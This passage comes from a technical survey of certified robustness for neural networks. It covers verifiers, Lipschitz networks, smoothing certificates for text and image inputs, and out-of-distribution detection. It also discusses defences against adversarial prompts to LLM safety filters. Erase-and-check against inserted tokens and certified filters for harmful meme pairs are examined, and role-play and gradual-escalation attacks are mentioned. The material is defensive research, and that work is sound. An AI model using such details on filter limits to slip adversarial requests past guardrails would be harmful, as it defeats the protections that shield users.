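Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, use a more exact description of the ReLU. They write the sum entering a unit as p − q, where p is the unit's output and q is the negative part that the ReLU removes. Neither number can be negative, and p × q must be zero because a sum cannot be positive and negative at once. Straight lines can only approximate this last condition, so the method adds a variable for every product of two such numbers and requires the table of products to be mathematically consistent and free of negative entries. Its bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases across 100 networks.

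The table has a row and a column for each of these numbers, so standard solvers become very slow as the network grows. Zhang and colleagues use a much smaller table instead, and in their tests the solving time grew only in proportion to network size. But a solver can get stuck on this smaller problem at a value above the true minimum, which would not be a valid lower bound. They therefore check separately that the solver has found the minimum, and only results that pass this check can count as proofs.

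### What exact verifiers can handle

Even the leading verifiers leave some bounds loose to save time. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that a network's inner units usually outnumber its outputs by several orders of magnitude, so most programs bound the inner units once and then refine only the final result. It describes a way to tighten the inner bounds with less computation. The developers of α,β-CROWN added this method to their verifier, and it cut the running time by more than half on one set of problems about the stability of controllers.

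α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition in 2025 and again in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 25 sets of test problems. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a set with two image-classifying transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team made these two shallow and narrow. They have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

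The scores rank the verifiers but don't show how many of a model's answers a verifier could certify in practice. With the two transformers, for example, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that a simple method could certify and images on which an attack succeeded.

One set of problems comes from aviation, where regulators have to approve safety-critical software. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how much working life a mechanical part has left from 400 to 800 sensor readings. In the robustness problems, 2 to 16 readings can change by 5 to 40%. Other problems concern whether the estimate moves in the right direction when readings get steadily higher or lower, or whether it stays within an expected range.

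This threat model resembles a real fault, since a failing sensor can make a few readings badly wrong and leave the others unchanged. If the network unexpectedly reported that a bearing was almost worn out, such a proof could rule out a few wrong readings as the cause, provided their errors stayed within the limit. The proof is feasible partly because the network is small.

### Lipschitz networks with billions of parameters

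Lipschitz certification can handle much larger networks because it needs no search. If no layer increases the distance between any two inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has.

Training such a network is harder, because an ordinary training step would make some layers stretch their inputs in certain directions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore makes each update a small rotation, which preserves length. Calculating a rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but the updates are so small that a few terms of a series give a nearly exact result. After each pass through the training data, the program corrects the accumulated error.

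The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that the usual operation for this, a convolution applied to each channel separately, preserves length only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks and with randomised smoothing on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the smoothing results. For the smoothed models, the column for unaltered images leaves out abstentions.

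| Model | Parameters | L2 radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 1 |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.14 | 60.0% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
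| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.5 | 60.0% | 47.6% | 2,000 |
| Smoothed transformer with a denoiser | about 0.9 billion | 0.5 | 59.4% | 51.6% | 10,000 |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters but was trained with extra images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has a larger gain over LiResNet, which certified 14.2%. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger radius.

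More training data may help more than a larger model. On CIFAR-10, making LipNeXt larger eventually reduced its certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. When they added generated images to the training data, a version with 512 million parameters classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certified 81.7% at a radius of 0.14. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had certified 58.4% at that radius in 2021.

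Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet answers than any Lipschitz network. A smoothed ResNet-50 is about an eightieth the size of LipNeXt but is almost 15 points ahead at a radius of 0.14. At a radius of 1, the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3%, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. However, smoothing requires running the model thousands of times and accepting a small error rate, which is practical for a single scan but probably not for live video.

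Rounding is still a concern with larger networks. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format with only eight binary digits of precision, and their formula for the radius doesn't account for rounding error. Anyone who also ran the network in that format would have to adjust the formula to account for it.

*CTBench* found that nearly all methods of training networks for L-infinity certificates beat their published results once carefully tuned, and that the resulting models make many of the same mistakes. A doctor who checks a surprising diagnosis with a second certified model should therefore not treat its agreement with the first as independent evidence.

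### Edits to a text and how to undo them

A language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as either image-classifying transformer in the 2025 competition. Lipschitz bounds are also hard to apply to it, because attention, which transformers use to combine information from different words, has no simple Lipschitz limit. Certification methods for language models therefore usually treat the model as a black box and run it on many versions of the input.

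A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. An attacker can replace, insert or delete a token. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of such changes that turns one into the other.

To show that an edit did not change the output, we have to check every text the attacker could have started from, a set that Zargarbashi and colleagues call the inverse ball. If the attacker inserted tokens, we check deletions from the observed text, and if the attacker deleted tokens, we check insertions. The table shows how many possible originals a 20-token text has with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

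| What the attacker did | What we check | Possible originals, one edit | Possible originals, three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted tokens | Deletions | 20 | 1,140 |
| Substituted tokens | Substitutions | about 1 million | about 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Deleted tokens | Insertions | about 1 million | about 2.2 × 10^17 |

Insertions are by far the easiest changes to check, because the observed text still contains the original. A program that searched for the original by making further insertions into the observed text would check an enormous number of cases and never find it.

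### Erase-and-check

Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, the defence mentioned earlier, in 2023. It runs a safety filter on a request and on versions of it with up to d tokens removed, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The last column is for an observed request of n = 100 tokens, with d = 20.

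| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + n × d − d(d − 1)/2 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | every choice of up to d tokens out of n | about 7 × 10^20 |

The method is therefore practical for text added at the end of the input, slow for inserted blocks, and infeasible for more than a few scattered tokens. Scattered tokens require 166,751 checks even with d = 3.

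The guarantee covers only harmful requests. Harmless requests are more likely to be blocked by mistake, because the filter has to pass every shortened version. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of 21 versions, it would block 19% of harmless requests. The real figure could be lower, since the versions are similar and the filter's mistakes on them would tend to coincide.

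### Smoothing over text edits

Randomised smoothing can cover scattered edits without listing them. One version deletes each token with probability p, classifies the remaining text, and takes a majority vote over many randomly shortened copies.

Suppose an attacker inserted r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is a random copy of the clean text. If a share v of the copies of the observed text vote for class A, then even in the worst case A's share on the clean text is at least

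1 − (1 − v)/p^r.

If the attacker instead deleted r tokens, the same reasoning in the other direction gives a share of at least v × p^r. For r substitutions, the share is at least p^r − (1 − v).

Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion and the classifier labels 95% of the copies A. A then remains the majority label after up to 21 insertions, 6 deletions or 5 substitutions to the clean text. The guarantee is strongest for insertions because most of the added tokens disappear from most copies. But the classifier receives only about a tenth of the text, or about four words of a 40-word news item.

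Zargarbashi and colleagues tested CERT-ED, an existing smoothing method for edit distance, on a model that sorts short news items into four topics. Certified accuracy fell quickly as the number of edits increased.

| Edits allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |

The proxy certificate, which takes less compute but limits false approvals only on average, approved correct answers for 66.3% of items with one inserted token and 23.5% with three.

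A radius of a few edits covers typing mistakes but not a rewritten sentence. A few edits can also reverse the meaning of a text, for example by adding "not". A certificate for one edit would then prove that the classifier's output stays the same when it should change.

### Images and text together

Some harmful requests combine a picture and a caption that are each harmless on their own. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter for such pairs against an attacker who both alters the picture and adds tokens to the text.

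Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case for changes to the picture and the text together, because separate certificates would not be enough. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a picture-text pair look unsafe. A permitted change to either the picture or the text might lower this share to 60%, which is still a majority, but both changes together could remove that majority. The researchers add Gaussian noise to the picture, replace some tokens at random, and apply the same statistical lemma that gives the radius for ordinary smoothing.

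The method was tested on memes that the filter classified as unsafe only when it processed the picture and text together. The averages below come from 100 pairs for which at least one method produced a useful certificate.

| Certificate | L2 radius for the picture | Tokens added to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

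Covering both inputs reduced the averages only slightly. But when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only method. Changing one or two words was often enough to make an unsafe pair safe.

The picture radii are large mainly because the filter answers "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies (about one in 22,000) look unsafe, rather than taking a majority vote. With σ = 1, a pair for which half the copies look unsafe then has a certified radius of about 3.9, whereas a majority vote would certify nothing. But the filter also blocks any harmless pair that exceeds this threshold, so its radii are not directly comparable with those of ordinary image classifiers.

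Certifying a pair with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

### Network traffic

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certifies language models with eight billion parameters that look for attacks on computer networks. A program writes the measurements of a connection, such as packet sizes and port numbers, into a prompt, and the model names the type of traffic. Li adds noise to the measurements before the program writes the prompt, so the certificate covers changes to the measurements but not edits to the text.

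The noise affects only the measurements an attacker can set directly, which are 14 of the 25 in one dataset. Each certificate takes 220 model runs. The table shows the share of correct answers certified at an L2 radius of 0.05, measured on the scaled data.

| Dataset | Model | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 68% |
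| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | – | 4% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | – | 10% |

Training with noise accounted for most of the improvement. On the last dataset, doubling the number of noisy training copies raised the results to 76% and 69%. Limiting the noise to the attacker's measurements helped less, adding 4 to 19 points on CIC-IDS-2018 compared with a model trained and tested with noise on every measurement.

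Protecting against an attacker who can change each of these measurements by 0.05 requires a certified L2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the dataset. On the first two datasets, Li certified correct answers for 55 to 100% of connections at that radius. Many radii were limited only by the small number of votes, since even 200 unanimous votes cannot certify a radius above 0.456 at the noise level Li used.

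The certificate assumes that all other measurements stay the same. But an attacker who sends larger packets also changes the data rate, and Li's noise does not cover such indirect effects. A real attack could therefore fall outside the certified region even if every direct change was small.

### What "the same output" means for free text

All of these certificates concern a choice from a short list, such as safe or unsafe, because the methods compare votes across many runs. Thousands of runs can return "unsafe", but a model that writes paragraphs may never produce the same paragraph twice.

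Requiring exactly the same words would be very strict, since even a change from "large" to "big" would count as a failure. If a model always picks the most likely next token, a 200-token answer stays the same only if all 200 choices do. Even if each choice had an independent 99% chance of being certifiable, the whole answer would be certifiable only 13% of the time.

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For such a model, stability has to refer to probabilities. We can pick a yes-or-no question about the answer, such as whether it names a particular disease, and certify that the probability of "yes" stays above some level. In the deletion example, if 95% of the answers to a prompt named the disease and an attacker had inserted five of the prompt's tokens, at least 91% of the answers to the clean prompt would have named it too.

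This requires a second program, or a person, to read and judge each answer. The certificate covers the model and the judge together. If the judge mistakes "no sign of the disease" for a diagnosis, the certificate can still be valid, but it guarantees that the mistaken verdict will stay the same. The rest of the answer can also change completely without affecting the certificate.

### The argument that no set of guardrails is enough

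In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails protects an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof seems to rule out the kind of guarantee that erase-and-check provides.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The argument starts from the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.

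1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt.
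3. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly needs a longer program. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

The proof establishes less than the announcement claims. The statements the checker cannot prove concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. A filter that blocks every prompt would stop every attack, although it would be useless. The search in step 2 also assumes that a program can pick out the forbidden prompts, which is what a filter has to do.

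*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about filters, in this case guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a given program. If "dangerous" is defined by what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow all the others. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones.

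Neither result contradicts a certificate, because a certificate covers a limited set of changes to a particular input. Erase-and-check with d = 20 covers every way of adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a request that the filter recognises as harmful. It does not cover 21 added tokens, or a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise. The attacks that Vassilev describes, which include role-play, poetic language and conversations that escalate gradually, usually change far more of the text than any current certificate covers.

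NIST's practical advice is sound, even though the proof is weaker than claimed. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails as people find them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. Smoothing certificates have to be recomputed after each update because they depend on the current model's votes. The erase-and-check guarantee holds for any filter that always classifies the same text the same way, so after an update the operator only has to remeasure how many unaltered harmful requests the filter catches.

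## What a certificate adds when the output is unusual

An output can be unusual because the input is unlike anything in the training data. A certificate doesn't guard against errors on such inputs, because a model can give the same wrong answer throughout a large certified region. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model therefore has to consider whether the scan is unlike the training data, as well as whether noise or tampering affected the result.

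### Confident answers far from the training data

In the two-input network from the earlier proof examples, A's margin at (1, 0.5) is 1 and the certified L2 radius is 0.5. Multiplying both inputs by 100 raises the margin to 100 and the certified radius to 50, even if all the training examples had values near 1 and so provide no basis for any answer at (100, 50).

Its confidence also rises. Classifiers usually convert scores into confidences that add up to 100%, and with two classes a margin of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−m)). That is 73% for a margin of 1 and almost 100% for a margin of 100. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) explains why this is normal for ReLU networks. These networks consist of finitely many linear pieces, so an input that keeps growing ends up in a piece that extends to infinity,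 where the winning margin almost always keeps growing too.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so photographs cannot move that far, but unfamiliar images within the normal range cause similar errors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues showed letters to an ordinary network trained only on digits, it classified them as digits with an average confidence of 91.5%.

Stability is weak evidence that an input is familiar. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) added noise to images and measured how much a standard familiarity score varied between the noisy copies. The score usually varied more for unfamiliar images. But in random pairs of one familiar image, from CIFAR-10, and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image had the more stable score only 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing median scores instead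 identified the familiar image 84% of the time. Some very unfamiliar images had highly stable scores, so Stoica and colleagues treat stability as evidence of familiarity only if the image's score is already high enough.

### Proving that confidence stays low

A classifier that is unsure about unfamiliar inputs can pass them to a person, but an attacker may be able to raise its confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, called GOOD, proves a limit on how far confidence can rise around a given image. It uses interval bounds to calculate the most by which each class's score can exceed each other class's score within the permitted region. If class k can lead class l by at most u(k, l), its confidence is at most

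1 / ( e^(−u(k,1)) + e^(−u(k,2)) + … + e^(−u(k,K)) ),

where K is the number of classes and u(k, k) is zero. With ten classes and no lead above 0.97, this gives 22.7%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to classifiers trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, none of which is a chimpanzee. An ordinary classifier was confident that the photograph belonged to one of the ten. A classifier trained to be unsure about unrelated images had low confidence on the original photograph, but became overconfident after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. For the GOOD classifier, they proved that no such change could raise the confidence in any class to 22.7%. The confidence in the top class is always at least 10%, its value when all ten classes are equally likely.

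GOOD trains a network on labelled familiar images and a large collection of unrelated ones, and penalises it when the upper bound on its confidence under small changes to an unrelated image is high. Some of the supposedly unrelated images show CIFAR-10 objects, and penalising those made the network unsure about familiar images too. GOOD therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of unrelated images with the lowest bounds. The resulting network classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of that design.

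GOOD reduces accuracy so little because it places no constraint on the network around familiar images. This also limits its use to the doctor. A proof that confidence is low everywhere within 0.01 of the observed scan can confirm a surprising refusal to diagnose, provided the perturbation was no larger than that. Confirming a surprising diagnosis would require a lower bound on confidence around the observed scan, and GOOD does not train for that.

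Meinke and colleagues found that GOOD worked only with fairly shallow networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it gave classifiers with less than 25% accuracy. Their alternative, ProoD, leaves the classifier uncertified and adds a small second network, which estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. The final confidence in a class is

q × (the classifier's confidence) + (1 − q) / K.

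The classifier's confidence cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound on q also limits the final confidence. With ten classes, if q stays below 0.1 throughout the region, the final confidence stays below 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, even if an attacker pushes the classifier's confidence to 1.

ProoD also prevents overconfidence far from the data. The second network's last layer combines ReLU outputs, which are never negative, using only negative weights. If at least one of these outputs grows as the input grows, the familiarity score falls, so q approaches zero and all classes become equally likely. The proof needs this mild condition, which held in every case the researchers checked.

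The table shows how well four methods separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The last three columns give the AUC, which is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random house number. The attacks changed only the house numbers, by up to 0.01 per pixel value. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on a different collection of unrelated images, which lowered its accuracy.

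| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Training to be unsure about unrelated images | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD's guarantee is almost exact, since attacks came within a point of it, but it is only slightly better than a coin toss.

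In practice a hospital also has to choose a confidence threshold, and the guarantees are weaker still at any single threshold. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, set the threshold so that each detector accepted 95% of familiar images. They calculated what share of unfamiliar images an attacker might get accepted, averaged over several image collections. For ProoD on CIFAR-10, the proven upper limit was 100%, and actual attacks succeeded on 86%. For GOOD, the figures were 72% and 48%.

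Detectors without proofs do even worse against larger perturbations. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images with perturbations of up to 8/255, about three times the limit used for GOOD and ProoD. They did not test those two methods. One leading detector's AUC fell from 99.5% to zero. The best earlier defence reached 41.5%, and the one they proposed reached 69.3%.

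Franco and colleagues also used smoothing to bound any classifier's confidence, though the bound covers only the smoothed version. They report a guaranteed AUC of 89% on CIFAR-10, but this does not guarantee performance against an attacker with a fixed perturbation limit, because the certified radius varies from image to image. An image that gets no certificate counts as having zero confidence, which improves the AUC if the image is unfamiliar. The half-space argument behind ordinary smoothing would give a clearer guarantee. With σ = 0.12, a perturbation of length 0.06 can raise an average confidence of 20% to at most 37%.

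### Anomaly detectors and the noise that hides anomalies

An anomaly detector has to notice small departures from normal, unlike a classifier meant to ignore noise. Factories use such detectors to find scratched or broken products, and usually train them only on pictures of good ones. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked five leading detectors on pictures of toothbrushes. The detectors' AUCs all fell from between 85% and 100% to zero when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

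Cao and colleagues first tried cleaning each picture with a diffusion model before passing it to the best of these detectors. Light cleaning left much of the attack in place, while heavy cleaning also removed the defects. With the heaviest cleaning, the AUC on unattacked toothbrushes fell to 36%.

Their own method, AdvRAD, uses this effect. It adds noise to a picture, restores it with a diffusion model trained on good products, and measures how much the restored picture differs from the original. A good product comes back almost unchanged, while a scratch disappears and leaves a large difference. The method doesn't need to distinguish the attack from the scratch, because it can remove both. Across 15 product types, its average AUC was 93.9% without an attack and 81.1% under attack.

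They certify the detector by smoothing its decision at each possible threshold and combining the results into a certified AUC. The table gives the results for the four products they report.

| Product | σ = 0.125, radius 0 | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.9% | 92.0% | 66.5% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
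| Toothbrush | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 98.3% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

Cao and colleagues say a major limitation is that strong smoothing noise can hide the anomaly. For bottles, doubling the noise reduced the AUC on unaltered pictures from 99.9% to 66.5%. Even the largest radius here, 0.2, is tiny. Spread evenly over a 256 by 256 pixel picture, it changes each value by about an eighth of a grey level.

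Using more noisy copies might reduce the need for strong noise. At σ = 0.125, the certified AUC at a radius of 0.2 was zero for all four products, which suggests that the number of copies limited the certified radius. With an error rate of 0.001, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.5σ, or 0.19 here, whereas 100,000 copies could certify up to 0.48.

The bright patch discussed earlier as an early sign of disease has an L2 length of 0.68. An ideal classifier given the exact noise-free values of the rest of the scan would detect the patch in about 75% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. A majority vote would then be right, with a certified radius of 0.34, half the length of the patch. The scans with and without the patch are only 0.68 apart, so if they get different diagnoses, their certified radii can't both exceed 0.34. A real network doesn't have those noise-free values,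 so noise may well hide the patch from it completely.

A hospital could make a rare finding easier to certify by requiring a smaller share of votes, as Delattre and colleagues do for "unsafe" warnings. They note that a low threshold normally weakens a certificate but is the cautious choice when the output is a warning. The hospital's certificate would then guarantee only that a suspicion of disease persists under small input changes, which is a weaker claim than a diagnosis.

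*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends certified anomaly detection to measurements over time, using a distance that allows for stretching and delays.

A guarantee about false alarms can hold even when a detector misses nearly all unusual inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that has a certified limit on false alarms and keeps learning from the unusual inputs it receives. An attack moved each unusual input towards the most similar familiar one. The false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, so the guarantee held, but the share of unusual inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

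### How a certificate changes the probabilities

How much a certificate should change the doctor's mind depends on how often unusual outputs are artefacts, and they can be artefacts far more often than ordinary outputs are. If one scan in 10,000 truly shows the disease, and perturbations turn one healthy scan in 10,000 into a false diagnosis, then about half of all diagnoses of the disease are artefacts, even though perturbations cause very few errors overall.

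Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a model's unusual outputs come from unaltered inputs, perturbations within the radius r caused 8%, and larger perturbations caused the other 2%. The model certifies 60% of the outputs from unaltered inputs and 60% of those caused by larger perturbations.

A sound certifier cannot certify any of the outputs in the 8% group, because each comes from an input that lies within r of a clean input with a different output. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* bases its detector on the same principle.

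| Source of the output | Before the check | Certified | Refused | If certified | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 90% | 54% | 36% | 97.8% | 80.4% |
| Perturbation within r | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 17.9% |
| Larger perturbation | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The entries in the "Certified" column add up to 55.2%, and dividing each entry by that total gives its probability after a certificate. The certificate reduces the chance of an artefact from 10% to 2.2%, entirely by ruling out small perturbations. An unaltered input is 45 times as likely as a larger perturbation both before and after the check.

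A refusal should worry the doctor less than it might seem to, because about 80% of refused outputs still come from unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* contrasts its approach with an earlier one by Shumailov and colleagues, which guarantees that every input it flags is adversarial but can miss some attacks. A flag from that kind of detector would show that the input was adversarial, which a refused certificate does not.

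Other assumptions can change the result a great deal. Each row below changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Unaltered, before | If certified | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 90% | 97.8% | 80.4% |
| Half of the outputs are artefacts (40% small, 10% larger perturbations) | 50% | 83.3% | 31.3% |
| Most artefacts come from larger perturbations (2% small, 8% larger) | 90% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
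| The model certifies only 10% of outputs from unaltered inputs | 90% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| All artefacts come from larger perturbations, and 90% of them get certificates | 90% | 85.7% | 97.3% |

A certificate makes an artefact less likely only if outputs from unaltered inputs get certificates more often than artefacts do. In the last two rows they get them less often, so a certificate makes an artefact slightly more likely. The last row describes an attacker who ignores the radius and aims for a certified wrong answer, as Ghiasi and colleagues did with their altered photographs. The doctor would then have more reason to trust a diagnosis that was refused a certificate than one that received it.

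Outputs from unaltered inputs can also be wrong. Suppose the 90% consists of 60% correct findings and 30% ordinary mistakes, and the model certifies 70% of the correct findings and 40% of the mistakes. It still certifies 60% of unaltered inputs overall. A certificate then raises the chance that the finding is correct from 60% to 76%. The chance of an ordinary mistake is 22%, ten times the remaining chance of an artefact. A doctor with a certified finding should therefore worry mainly about the model's own errors, including those on unfamiliar scans.

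### Choosing one output from a million

Smoothing certificates have an error rate, usually 0.001, for each run of the procedure. A hospital that certifies a million outputs can therefore expect up to about 1,000 false certificates, possibly including those for the outputs that attract attention.

Selection can make false certificates common among rare diagnoses, even when the error rate is low. Suppose 20 of a million scans show a rare disease, and 12 of these get certificates. On another 10,000 scans, the disease wins the first small vote, but its true vote share is exactly one half. With an error rate of one in a thousand, up to 10 of those scans may get a false certificate, so up to 10 of the 22 certified cases could be false.

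The standard correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of outputs. If each of a million certificates has an error rate of one in a billion, the chance that even one is false is at most 0.001, whether or not the errors are related. Zargarbashi and colleagues divide the error rate in the same way among the images they use for calibration.

This correction has little effect on the radius when there are many votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the maximum radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ. For the doctor's scan, where 99,000 of 100,000 copies agreed at σ = 0.5, it falls from 1.145 to about 1.13. With only 1,000 votes, the maximum falls more, from about 2.5σ to 2.0σ.

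These small changes also show that most false certificates overstate the true radius only slightly. If the true vote is tied, sampling error may produce a certified radius just above zero, but almost never one of 0.1. The hospital could therefore remove nearly all of the ten false certificates above by requiring a modest minimum radius.

The divisor should include every output from which the doctor could have picked a surprising one, even those nobody examined closely, as well as repeated attempts. Someone who certifies the same scan ten times and reports the largest radius has an error rate of up to about 1%. Cullen and colleagues' radius formula uses a lower limit on the top class's score and an upper limit on the runner-up's, so the stated error rate has to cover both limits.

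A simpler solution is to certify the chosen scan again with new noise and use only the new result. The doctor chose the scan before the program drew this noise, so the error rate of 0.001 applies to the new certificate regardless of how the doctor chose. Repeating the test on the ten scans with false certificates in the example would leave about 0.01 false certificates on average. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates don't need this correction because they have no sampling error.

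Average guarantees, such as those of proxy certificates, do not apply to a hand-picked output, no matter how much new noise is used. An average limit of 5% allows 5,000 false approvals among 100,000 scans. If only 100 of those scans received the rare diagnosis, all 100 could be false approvals without exceeding the limit. The guaranteed AUCs of GOOD and ProoD are also averages, although the confidence bound used to calculate them holds for each image.

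### Checks that cover the remaining explanations

Repeating the scan is the most direct test for random noise, because the new scan contains new noise. Unlike a certificate, this test works for noise of any size. Suppose a repeat scan reproduces 95% of findings from unaltered inputs but only 5% of artefacts. In the original example, a finding that reappears then has a 99.4% chance of coming from an unaltered input based on the repeat scan alone, compared with 97.8% based on a certificate alone and 99.9% based on both.

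A repeat scan helps much less if the cause of the unusual output is still there. An attacker who controls the hospital's image store can alter both scans, and a damaged detector can leave the same mark on each. A second scanner, preferably of a different make, can reveal a fault in the first. It can also show whether the model has been relying on something that only one machine produces, such as a black border. A different kind of test, such as a blood test or a biopsy, is a more independent check because it does not depend on images.

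Provenance checks detect tampering directly. If the scanner digitally signs each file, anyone can later verify that not one bit has changed. A certificate has to assume a limit on how much an attacker changed the input after the scan, and a valid signature shows that this change was zero. The signature does not cover noise, changes made before the scanner signed the file, or an attacker who has the signing key.

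None of these input checks would catch a model that misreads a genuine scan. In the example with 60% correct findings and 30% ordinary mistakes, getting the same finding from a repeat scan raises the chance that it is correct only to 66%, because the model will probably make the same mistake again. An independently trained model can help more. If it agrees with 90% of correct findings and 20% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance from 66% to about 90%.

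That calculation depends on the two models making different mistakes. If they learned from the same scans and the second model agrees with 70% of the first one's errors, its agreement raises the chance only to 72%. The second model should therefore be trained on different data, ideally from another hospital, which also offers some protection if someone poisoned the first model's training set. Agreement is weaker evidence against a deliberate attack, because Szegedy and colleagues found that some altered images also fool networks trained on different data.
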